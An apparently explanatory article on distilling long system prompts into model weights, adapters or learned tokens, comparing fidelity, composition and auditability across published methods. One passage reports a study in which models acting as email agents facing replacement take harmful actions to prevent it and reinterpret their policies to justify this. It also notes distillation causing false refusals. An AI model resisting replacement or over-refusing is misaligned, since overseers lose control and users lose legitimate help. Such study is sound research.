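# Distilling Long Behavioral Prompts into Learned Tokens: Fidelity, Composition and Auditability

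## What a behavioral prompt does and where its effect can be stored

A behavioral prompt is text that an operator (the company or person deploying a language model) puts before a conversation to set the model's role, style, rules and limits. It is usually the system prompt, which users of a chat service do not normally see. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four typical parts of a production system prompt: a persona, the model's capabilities, its constraints and an output format. System prompts can be long. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) reports the lengths for three coding agents as 245 lines for Google's Gemini CLI, 298 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 1,490 (about 78,000 characters) for Anthropic's Claude Code.

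The basic method for getting the same behavior without the prompt text is context distillation, which trains a model that doesn't see the prompt to match the outputs of one that does. The model that sees the full prompt is the teacher, and the model or token being trained is the student. Whether replacing the prompt is worthwhile depends on three properties. Fidelity is how closely the compressed form reproduces the behavior of the full prompt, rule by rule. Composition is whether several compressed prompts still work when an operator combines them, reorders them or nests one in another. Auditability is whether someone can find out what the compressed form does, and whether that is any easier than for a model whose behavior came from human preference data. Most experiments on these properties use models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the largest commercial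 systems.

### How a prompt reaches later text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own integer in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this for each token in the reply.

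*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) describes what happens inside one round. The model first replaces each integer with an embedding, a list of *d* numbers set during training (*d* is 4,096 in a typical 8-billion-parameter model). The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and a final linear map turns the result into a score for each vocabulary entry. Learned tokens are possible because the layers can process any list of *d* numbers, even one that is not the embedding of a real word.

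Within a layer, tokens affect one another only through attention. As Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, explain it, the layer computes three vectors from each token: a query (roughly, what information is relevant at this position), a key (what the token has to offer) and a value (the content it contributes). The weight that position *t* gives to an earlier position *i* is

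a(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d_k) / Σ_{j ≤ t} exp(q_t · k_j / √d_k)

where d_k is the length of a key. The layer then averages the values using these weights. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose the prompt contains "Answer in French". At each position of the reply, queries can match the keys of those three words, and their values then push the output toward French. This happens again for every generated token.

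The sum runs only over positions up to *t*, so the keys and values of a prompt at the start do not depend on anything the user types later. A server can compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. The prompt directly influences later tokens only through this cache, so a different set of vectors with the same effect on attention would do the same job as the text.

### What long prompts cost, and what plain text offers

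An agent sends its system prompt with every request (*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, 2026), so the operator pays for its length each time. Caching has removed much of that expense. At the prices in Anthropic's developer documentation (*Prompt caching*), sending a 3,000-token prompt to Claude Opus 5.5 a million times costs $12,000 at the full rate of $4 per million tokens. At the cached rate of $0.20, it costs $600, plus a charge whenever the server rewrites the cache. By default, a cache entry expires after five minutes without use, and editing the prompt invalidates the cache from the edit onward. The purely financial case for compression therefore looks weak for a busy service on a hosted model.

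Even after caching, the prompt's stored vectors take up memory, and each new token still attends to them. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) gives the size per token as layers × 2 × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number, which comes to 112 KiB for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. A prompt as long as Claude Code's, roughly 20,000 tokens at four characters each, would fill about 2 GiB on that model. Delay and memory use both grow with the number of tokens in the context, according to *You don't need long context* (2026). The prompt also takes up space in the context window that user text could use, a drawback that *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) lists alongside the added computation. These effects are small for a prompt of a few hundred tokens.

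Models also drift noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, according to a 2024 study by Li and colleagues described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) proposes that this happens because the prompt has a fixed number of tokens, so its share of attention shrinks as the context grows. Xiang gave Pythia and Qwen models pairs of prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the internal states stayed. After *t* tokens the difference had fallen roughly as t^−α, with α around 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models beyond the first layers. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when the text becomes ten times as long. The paired prompts differed in wording, language or topic, not in the rules they set, so the exponent doesn't measure how well models follow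 instructions. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off in multi-turn tests and that reminders reduce it.

Compression may not stop this fading, because a single learned token at the start of a chat competes for attention with the same growing text. Storing the prompt's effect in the weights avoids that competition, and *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports less drift for personas trained into a model.

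An operator who replaces the text also gives up a prompt that people can read, edit, compare and delete. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares two published versions of a Claude prompt and finds that the newer one adds a ban on reproducing lyrics and drops a passage about ending abusive conversations. Willison has also noted a passage about the US presidency that Anthropic removed, with a single deletion, once a newer model's training data made it unnecessary.

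Text can also be checked mechanically. Mason found four direct contradictions in Claude Code's prompt, where one part demanded constant use of a task-list tool and another forbade it. By Mason's count, a static check without a language model could have caught 20 of the 21 problems found in that analysis. No comparable check exists for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Outsiders can inspect less of this text than operators can, though. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, the one used in some chats with web search off.

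### Where else the effect can sit

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) divides the alternatives into methods that keep the weights fixed and act on the input, and methods that train information into the weights. The division is useful, though some of the most interesting methods have features of both groups because they need training but store the result in the input.

The most direct place to store a prompt's effect is the model's weights. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the model on replies it generated without the prompt, scoring them against a teacher that has the prompt. The change can also go into a low-rank adapter (LoRA), as in the work of Bhargava and colleagues. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and training adjusts only those two. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means 65,536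 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. An engineer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the model.

In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) freeze the model's weights and train a single input vector until the model behaves as if the prompt were there. Each new prompt needs its own training run. Mu and colleagues avoid this by training a model once to compress arbitrary prompts into the activations of a few gist tokens, using a mask that stops later tokens from attending to the original prompt. Eyuboglu and colleagues train the cached keys and values directly, but to replace documents rather than behavioral rules.

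A control token is defined by labelled training data rather than by a finished prompt. Developers use a labelling rule to attach the token to training text, then use the token at run time to request text of that kind. In conditional training, the model sees all the data, good and bad, with control tokens marking which is which.

| Where the effect sits | What changes | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
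| Prompt text | Only the input | Anyone who can edit the prompt |
| Weights | The model, for every user of that copy | Whoever holds the earlier weights |
| Separate LoRA adapter | A small file beside the frozen model | Whoever decides which adapters the server loads |
| One learned vector | One position in the input | Whoever assembles the input |
| Activations from a compressor | Cached keys and values, after one-time training of the compressor | Whoever manages the cache |
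| Control token | The weights during training, then one marker in the input | Whoever writes the input can omit the marker; only the developer can retrain the model |

The usual way to shape behavior in the weights is preference fine-tuning, which involves no prompt. In one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Another form, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. Preference fine-tuning has a formal link to distilling a prompt.

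### Measuring the distance between teacher and student

Most of these methods train the student by shrinking a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when they are identical, and it depends on which distribution comes first. With P for the teacher's next-token probabilities and Q for the student's:

Forward KL: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

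Reverse KL: KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x) / P(x)]

In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, the teacher assigns probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student assigns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Forward KL is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Reverse KL is about 0.092 nats.

The two are close here because the student is only mildly wrong. Suppose instead that the third token opens a refusal, which the prompt calls for one time in ten, and that the student has nearly lost it, with probabilities of (0.75, 0.249, 0.001). Forward KL rises to about 0.37, but reverse KL rises only to 0.10. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern. Forward KL penalizes a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL penalizes it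 for producing what the teacher considers unlikely, and does little to correct it on options it never tries. In the paper's test on mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL was highly uncertain at 6.8% of tokens, compared with 18.5% for its teacher.

*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) adds that forward and reverse KL have the same minimum whenever the student can match the teacher exactly. A student given one vector in place of 3,000 tokens of rules probably cannot, so the choice of direction affects which behaviors it retains. Reverse KL looks riskier for a prompt whose important rules rarely apply.

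### Controllability as five tests

Controllability is how well an operator can switch a behavior on or off, set its strength, combine it with others, override it, and remove it permanently. Permanent removal is included because a behavior that has been switched off may return.

Switching is the simplest to test. The test sends the same requests with and without the stored form and checks that the answers without it match the original model's. A learned vector on a frozen model always passes this check. Merged weights can be switched off only by loading another model. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) keeps one LoRA adapter per distilled context and selects among them for each query. This makes switching possible again, but adds the risk of loading the wrong adapter, or of loading one when none applies.

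For strength, *DIAL* (2026) supplies a usable scale. It defines an adherence level α by mixing the model's predictions with and without an instruction:

p_α ∝ p_without^(1−α) × p_with^α

Setting α = 1 is ordinary prompting. If a refusal has probability 0.2 without the instruction and 0.5 with it, and everything else is treated as one alternative, then α = 0.5 gives a refusal probability of 0.33 and α = 2 gives 0.8. Above α = 2, the text starts to lose coherence. *DIAL* trains a small adapter to imitate these mixtures, so the operator can choose a level for each request. Bhargava and colleagues get intermediate strengths by stopping training early, which requires a separate set of weights for each strength. With an "always sad" prompt, negative sentiment rose smoothly during training.

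Testing combination means running two stored prompts together, in both orders, and scoring each prompt's rules separately. The fair baseline is both full texts in one prompt, because their rules can conflict even before the prompts are stored.

The evidence on override conflicts. Bhargava and colleagues report that models with a prompt trained in still respond to further prompting, and that supplying the same prompt again can even help. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a re-prompted Llama 3 beat Meta's published score of 79.6% by 1.4 points. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restored the original context to distilled students and found that accuracy fell in 8 of 14 configurations, where the context often overturned answers that had been right without it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to standard training, which constrains the student only when the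 context is absent. The results need not contradict each other, because the training methods differ (Wang and colleagues updated all the weights and trained on the student's own replies). Both groups also restored the same instructions, so an operator who wants to know about override would need to test a contrary instruction.

A prompt's effect is trivial to remove if it is stored in a separate file or vector, but hard to remove once it has been merged into the model's weights. Bhargava and colleagues trained a model on one news item and then on a second. Subtracting the first item's weight change isn't enough to undo only that item, because the second round of training started from a model that already contained it. The safe route is to go back to the original weights and train the second item again.

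## Training the prompt's behavior into the model's weights

Context distillation into weights takes four steps:

1. Choose the queries, meaning the user messages or other text that the student will practice on.
2. Collect an answer to each one. In off-policy training, the answers come from the prompted teacher or from existing data. In on-policy training, the unprompted student writes them.
3. At every token of each answer, compare the teacher's probabilities (with the prompt) to the student's (without it), and adjust the student's weights to shrink the KL divergence between them.
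4. Drop the prompt and run the student alone.

The student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, so nobody has to label the answers. Teacher and student usually start as the same model, so at first they differ only in that the teacher sees the prompt. Published versions of the method differ mainly in where the queries and answers come from.

### The first experiments

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation at Anthropic, with a much longer prompt than most later studies. It ran to 4,600 words and consisted of 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The loss was

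L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training.

Fine-tuning a model on a prompt's text has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next, while fine-tuning on the list teaches the model that text tends to look like the list, so it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new document. Distillation trains the model to continue as if the prompt had come first.

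To build the training data, the team placed the prompt before samples of text, half from ordinary pretraining data and half from questions and answers on the website Stack Exchange. They ran a 52-billion-parameter model once on each sample, stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position, and grouped all other tokens into a 51st category. They then trained student models of every size on this data. The smaller students therefore learned from a larger model as well as from the prompt, so only the 52-billion-parameter student isolates the prompt's effect.

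The distilled models came close to the prompted ones. Both produced less toxic text than the original models, and at the larger sizes the reductions were similar. Crowdworkers who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the team calls weak evidence that distillation lost something. The comparison wasn't very sensitive, though, since a prompt cut down to a single example conversation did about as well against the full prompt as the distilled models did.

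Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned the method into a more general recipe. The developer supplies a source of queries, a template for what the teacher reads, a template for what the student reads, and a rule *f* that extracts the part of the teacher's output worth learning. Training then maximizes

E_x E_y [ log P_student( f(y) | T_student(x) ) ], with y sampled from P_teacher( · | T_teacher(x) )

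where x is a query, y is the teacher's output and the two T's are the templates. In practice they matched token probabilities, which they approximated with 100 sampled tokens per position to save memory.

The main test used ten tasks from a collection of language tasks with written instructions. On a measure of word overlap with reference answers, an 11-billion-parameter model scored 9.0 without the instructions and 43.4 with them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them. The student recovered about 75% of the difference between the no-prompt and full-prompt scores, a share called the gap closed. The teacher read 11.1 times as many tokens as the student.

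Examples in a prompt transferred even better than instructions did. In a test on writing database queries, a 6.7-billion-parameter student distilled from eight worked examples per database scored 27.9%, and its teacher scored 28.2%. Fine-tuning directly on the same examples gave 18.9%. The extraction rule also lets a student skip the teacher's intermediate steps. One small model could at first add eight-digit numbers only by writing out the steps, but after distillation it gave the answer directly with 95% accuracy.

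Snell and colleagues also found that a student can learn the wrong rule from badly chosen queries. They trained a student to perform one of four classification tasks when it saw that task's number, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared only with its own task's type of input, the student scored 68% with the right number but still scored 61% with the wrong one, so it was mostly going by the type of input. When every number appeared with all the input types, the student scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one. The same problem could arise with a behavioral rule. If every training query that calls for a refusal is also rude, the student may learn to refuse requests because they are rude.

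### Prompt Baking

Prompt Baking, the method of Bhargava and colleagues, is an off-policy version for chat models that stores the result in a LoRA adapter. It looks for the weights θ_u that minimize

KL( P_θ(· | u) ‖ P_θu(·) )

where u is the prompt and θ stands for the original weights. Since nobody can compute this over all possible texts, the prompted model writes a batch of answers, and training adds up the KL divergence at each token and averages over the answers. The direction is forward KL.

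The team varies the answers by having the prompted model respond to questions from an existing dataset. For instruction prompts on any topic, they used SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. This is convenient because a new prompt doesn't need a new dataset, and training can finish in as little as five minutes. But because the questions aren't chosen to match the prompt, a rule about refunds, for example, may hardly come up during training.

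On held-out questions, the baked models performed within 8% of the prompted model for a range of instruction prompts. For prompts made of worked reasoning examples, the gap was within 1.4% on all six benchmarks. The team also used a correlation measure to compare the probabilities that the "always sad" model and the prompted model gave to whole answers. The paper gives two conflicting starting values for this measure (−16.24 and 0.69), but both versions end above 0.95.

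The team reports that stopping training early on the sad prompt produced a model that wrote moderately sad text throughout, rather than switching between neutral and very sad answers. Stopping early worked less well for facts. Half-baking a news item sometimes caused the model to invent related information, and models were more likely to bring up recently baked facts unprompted. An operator would want to check whether baked rules also come up unprompted, since mentioning a refund policy in every chat doesn't make a model better at following the prompt.

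Since re-prompting a baked model can strengthen the effect further, Bhargava and colleagues devised a procedure called Prompt Pursuit, in which the teacher is the current model with the prompt added back:

KL( P_θ̄u(· | u) ‖ P_θu(·) )

The bar means gradients don't flow through the teacher. As the student gets closer to the target, the target moves further in the same direction. On instruction-following tasks, this raised accuracy by 15–40% over the original prompted model. Amplifying the prompt's effect is useful when the prompt is meant to produce something with no upper limit, like correct answers. If the prompt is meant to make the model cautious, the amplified model could refuse far more than the operator intended.

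The persona results are the strongest argument for using weights in long chats. On the persona-consistency test from the 2024 study of drift, baked models kept a nearly constant persona through the dialogue, while prompted models became less consistent. The baked personas were also stronger than the prompted ones, so baking made the persona more stable but did not exactly reproduce the prompt's effect.

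### Letting the student write the answers

In off-policy training, the student learns only from text it did not generate, but once deployed it has to continue its own text. If it starts an answer in a way the prompted teacher never would, it has not been trained to recover.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* deals with this mismatch through a method called OPCD. In each training step, the student answers a batch of 128 queries without the prompt, writing up to 512 tokens each. The teacher then reads the prompt, the query and the student's answer, and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position. The loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the answer:

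L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ], with y sampled from π_θ(· | x)

Here x is the query, c is the prompt, y is the student's answer, and y_<t is the part of y before token *t*. π_θ is the student and π_T is the teacher. After 50 steps, the student has trained on 6,400 of its own answers.

Suppose the prompt is "Answer in French" and the student starts an answer with "The". The student gives "The" a probability of 0.90, "La" 0.05, and everything else 0.05. The teacher, which has the prompt in its context, gives them 0.02, 0.93 and 0.05. The reverse KL at that position is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.02) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.93) + 0, or about 3.28 nats, and the large value comes from "The". Training therefore strongly lowers the student's probability of "The" at the position where it made the mistake.

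OPCD restricts the sum to the student's 256 most likely tokens. If "La" were not among them, the loss would lower the probability of "The" without directly raising that of "La". This could matter for rules that the model almost never follows on its own, because the right token may not be among the 256.

The two behavioral prompts in the tests are short, at under 200 words each. The medical prompt asks for careful, well-reasoned answers to multiple-choice questions. The safety prompt sets out how to judge whether a statement is offensive or hateful, so it tests classification and says little about refusals. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B, on about 500 test questions per prompt:

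| Condition | Medical prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 59.4% | 30.7% |
| Prompted | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 76.3% | 83.1% |

On-policy training scores 5.3 points higher than the other method on the medical prompt and ties with it on the safety prompt. For the two larger models, its lead is 1.1 to 3.8 points. With 500 questions, sampling error alone is around 2 points, so the advantage looks real but modest.

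The 30.7% is oddly low, since random guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no safety questions. The unprompted model probably failed to give a usable answer much of the time. If so, part of what the prompt supplied and the student learned was the answer format.

### Why students can outscore their teachers

On the medical prompt, the on-policy student closed 241% of the gap between no prompt and the full prompt. A perfect copy of the prompt's effect would close 100%, so training must have added something the prompt alone didn't give.

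The gain probably comes from practice, since the student trained on questions from the same datasets as the test questions, while the prompted model got no training. The study gives this explanation for its own mathematics and games experiments, calling the extra data an additional learning signal. The training data contains no correct-answer labels, but thousands of rounds can still teach the student the right format and concentrate its probability on the teacher's preferred answers. A student could gain accuracy this way while ignoring the medical prompt's request to cite relevant principles, which the accuracy score doesn't measure. A useful control would be to distill an irrelevant prompt on the same queries and measure how much accuracy still rises.

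The choice of checkpoints also inflates the students' scores. The team saved a copy of the model every two steps and reported the average of the three copies that did best on the test set. Averaging the top three of about 25 noisy scores raises the result, and the prompted model had no such advantage. The comparison between on-policy and off-policy training is less biased if checkpoints were chosen the same way for both.

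Wang and colleagues later built on the same code and data, but averaged the last three checkpoints regardless of score. The table shows the percent accuracy of the three models that both studies tested, with no prompt, with the prompt, and after on-policy distillation.

| Prompt and model | 50 steps, best checkpoints | 100 steps, last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 / 72.2 / 76.7 | 65.8 / 79.2 / 77.1 |
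| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 / 66.4 / 76.3 | 60.0 / 73.2 / 74.8 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 / 52.6 / 62.3 | 51.4 / 61.4 / 58.9 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 / 75.3 / 79.6 | 74.1 / 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 / 69.5 / 83.1 | 60.8 / 74.1 / 73.8 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 / 72.7 / 78.1 | 66.9 / 75.7 / 73.3 |

In the original study, the student beats the prompted model in all six rows, by 4.3 to 13.6 points. In the later study, it beats the prompted model in only one row, by 1.6 points, and falls short by up to 2.5 points in the other five. Checkpoint selection can't explain the whole difference between the studies. Wang and colleagues optimized a separate prompt for each model, which gave the students stronger teachers to match, and they used a single training run per setting. Even the unprompted Llama-3.2-3B's score on the safety questions differs by 30 points between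 the studies, so the test conditions weren't identical.

The later numbers are probably the better guide to what an operator would get. In those results, the students closed between 35% and 112% of the gap and usually performed slightly worse than the prompt they replaced.

### Fixed teachers and forgetting

OPCD keeps the teacher frozen by default. When the teacher instead shared the student's changing weights, accuracy on the medical prompt fell from 56.8% to 50.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it fell from 53.9% to 18.8%. OPCD attributes the drops to the changing target, which can make training diverge. Prompt Pursuit reports large gains with a changing teacher, so the problem isn't universal, but a frozen teacher is the safer default. It also keeps the target fixed at the original prompted model's behavior, which matters if fidelity is the aim.

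Any change to the weights can damage abilities unrelated to the prompt. In the OPCD experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the safety prompt with a larger teacher, then tested on the medical questions. The on-policy student kept its original accuracy and scored about 4 points higher than the off-policy one. On IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, a student scored 67.3% before training on a navigation game, 67.1% after on-policy training and 65.1% after off-policy training. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, all three scores were within half a point of one another.

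Wang and colleagues saw more damage, with their 8-billion-parameter Llama losing substantial accuracy on the safety questions during on-policy training on medical ones. This may be partly because they trained for 100 steps, while the original study used 50. Bhargava and colleagues, who changed only an adapter, found losses of at most 3.4% on unrelated benchmarks. In one experiment, Snell and colleagues mixed about 65,000 ordinary instruction examples with 10,000 distillation examples as a precaution, and general performance held steady. None of these tests measured whether a model still refuses the requests it refused before, so an operator who distills a prompt into a safety-trained model should test that separately.

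### Safety distillation in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used context distillation in a widely released model family. The developers put a short safety instruction, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before adversarial requests, had the model answer, and then fine-tuned it on those answers without the instruction. This simpler variant trains on the text of the answers rather than matching probabilities. Where annotators had labelled the type of risk, the developers could replace the generic instruction with a template for that category. For misinformation, the template told the model to refute the claim, add context and point to other sources. Tailored templates improved safety scores more than the generic instruction did.

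Distilling on ordinary, helpful requests led to more false refusals, so Meta used only adversarial ones. Even on these, answers that were already good could become vague, because the model overemphasized the safety instruction and fell back on generic concerns. Meta therefore scored the original and distilled answers with its safety reward model and added the distilled answer to the training data only if it scored higher. This filter limits the harm, but it also means that the student learns the prompt's behavior only where the reward model scores it above the original answer.

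Meta kept using a prompt after distillation. According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), all the evaluations in the Llama 2 report used a safety prompt, which later became the default system prompt in the official code. Distillation had evidently not captured everything the prompt could do.

### Deliberative alignment and its successors

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies the idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. For each conversation, they put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification into the system prompt, and the model reasons about the request and answers it. A reward model with access to the specification filters the results. The developers then delete the system prompt from the data and fine-tune the model on both the reasoning and the answers.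 In a final reinforcement learning stage, only the reward model has access to the specification.

Snell and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning steps in their arithmetic experiment so that the student would learn to skip them. OpenAI keeps the teacher's reasoning because it refers to the policies. The student learns to recall the relevant rule and reason from it, so its output at run time retains some trace of the deleted text. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The two models differ in many other respects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from distilling the specification.

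OpenAI didn't release its policies or training data. *STAR-1* (2025) offers an open version with about a thousand examples. Its policies cover eight categories of harm and draw on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes the answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines using a stronger reasoning model to teach a weaker one this way. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but the students kept some unsafe behavior that the study traces to their base models.

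*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests the supervised stage without the reinforcement learning. The researchers put models in the role of a company email agent that learns it may be replaced and has a chance to do something harmful to prevent it. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 68% of cases before training. Fine-tuning on reasoning and answers that followed a written specification reduced this to 48%. Training the model on documents discussing the specification before fine-tuning it reduced the rate to 5%. Qwen3-32B started at 54% and fell to 14% with fine-tuning alone and 7% with both steps.

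Their explanation also applies to distillation, because example answers are compatible with many rules and the student may learn the wrong one. In one demonstration, two copies of a model were trained on the same statements about cheese. One came to prefer affordable things in general and the other American things in general, depending on which specification its earlier training had described. When the specification contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%.

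Several 2026 projects use on-policy distillation for safety, with the per-token comparison serving as a reward. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains reasoning models against a teacher, a frozen copy of the model that is given a safety prompt. It chooses the prompt by measuring the teacher flip rate, how often adding the prompt turns an unsafe response into a safe one. Any operator could run this check before distilling, because a student can't learn a rule from a teacher that doesn't follow it. The method gave a better balance of safety and reasoning ability than off-policy training on the same data. The largest gain was 8.85 points, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

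*EOPSA* (2026) addresses the false refusals Meta ran into by giving the teacher two opposite hidden prompts. The teacher is instructed to refuse harmful requests without partial compliance, and to answer benign ones without refusals or safety disclaimers. The developer has to sort the requests during training, and the student has to tell them apart at run time. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that safety training also makes the model's answers less expressive, and recalibrates the teacher before distillation to counter this.

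### Control without a prompt to delete

After distillation, changing one rule means editing the prompt, running the teacher again, retraining and retesting, because no identifiable part of the weights corresponds to that rule. Updates are possible, since Snell and colleagues overwrote the old task numbers with a second round of training, but only the version with well-mixed queries worked properly.

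Putting the prompt back doesn't restore the earlier kind of control either. In Wang and colleagues' medical test, the distilled Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. The prompt overturned 15.7% of the answers that had been right without it. The researchers' remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

β · KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | x, c) )

This term penalizes the student for answering differently when the prompt c is present. Its weight β was usually 0.5. Gradients don't flow through the first distribution, so only the prompted behavior changes. With this term, the model scored 75.3% with the prompt restored, and the share of overturned answers fell to 1.6%.

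The remedy can make the model harder to steer by prompt. In a navigation game where hints still helped the distilled student, anchoring cut its win rate with hints from 86.5% to 70.1%. A model that has learned to treat a prompt as redundant might also give too little weight to the edited version an operator supplies after changing a rule.

The forum post *what if parameter updates were text* argues that distillation can give more control than reinforcement learning. It proposes searching for prompts that help a model complete tasks, then distilling them. Every change to the weights then comes from a readable text, which a person can edit or veto before training. This is an advantage over a reward signal, whose effects are hard to predict. But the text records what the teacher read, and in the experiments with task numbers and cheese, the students learned something else from the examples.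 The record also needs to include the query set and the original weights so that an operator can repeat the training with one rule changed.

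## Learning one token that stands for one prompt

An operator can also replace a prompt's text with a vector trained to reproduce the prompt's effect. The vector is a new entry in the model's embedding table, and training adjusts only its numbers (4,096 of them for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model).

In each training step, the software places the vector before a query, runs the model and computes a loss from its output. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each of the vector's 4,096 numbers would alter the loss. The optimizer changes only the vector, but this calculation passes back through every layer, so a training step needs considerably more memory and computation than running the model.

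*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) trained vectors this way on labelled examples and called a row of them a soft prompt. On a set of language-understanding tasks, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning for an 11-billion-parameter model but fell behind it for smaller ones. A soft prompt is typically 10 to 100 times smaller than a LoRA adapter, according to *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026).

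Training the vector leaves the model's weights unchanged, so removing the vector from the input restores the model's original output probabilities exactly. But the operator needs to start a new conversation, because replies written with the vector stay in the context and can influence later ones.

The vector affects the output the same way prompt text does, through the keys and values that later tokens attend to. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) studied this in a frozen 20-billion-parameter model with a soft prompt of 256 vectors. The soft prompt moved the model's predictions most of the way to those of a version trained with reinforcement learning. It worked mainly through response tokens attending to it directly, and much less by changing how the model processed the question. Written instructions with the same intent did not reproduce the effect.

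### Compressing a toxic prompt

Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, trained a soft prompt to imitate a text prompt, so they needed no labelled examples. They minimized

E_x [ KL( p(x | x_h) ‖ q(x | θ_n) ) ]

where x_h is the prompt text, θ_n is a soft prompt of *n* vectors, and x is text from a large general corpus. Each prompt took 75,000 steps, or one to four hours on a single GPU, for GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

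As the team reduced the number of vectors in the soft prompt, the model's answers about specific details got worse faster than its answers about the general subject. One test passage described two bakers in Paris, Frank and Cindy, who love to travel. With a single vector, the model still gave extra probability to "Frank" and "France" but had lost most of the rest. Compressing a behavioral prompt could lose exact limits, such as a 30-day refund period, in the same way.

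Toxicity control depends much less on details. The team wrote one context of about 900 tokens full of toxic text and another made of kind sentences. For each new token, the model runs three times: on the conversation alone, on the conversation after the kind context, and on the conversation after the toxic one. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that a candidate word gets after the kind and toxic contexts, its final probability is proportional to

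p(word) × [ p₊ / (p₊ + p₋) ]^ω

where ω sets the strength. A word with p₊ = 0.02 and p₋ = 0.08 has a ratio of 0.2, while a neutral word has 0.5. At ω = 2 these become 0.04 and 0.25, so the neutral word gains a factor of about six over the toxic one.

Wingate and colleagues wanted to compress the toxic context because it nearly filled GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens. On 2,000 test prompts, almost all the compressed versions reduced toxicity at least as well as the full text, and a single vector was often the best. They suggest that the shortest soft prompts keep only the essential attribute, toxicity. This is an easy case for compression because the vector only has to represent one quality for the model to avoid.

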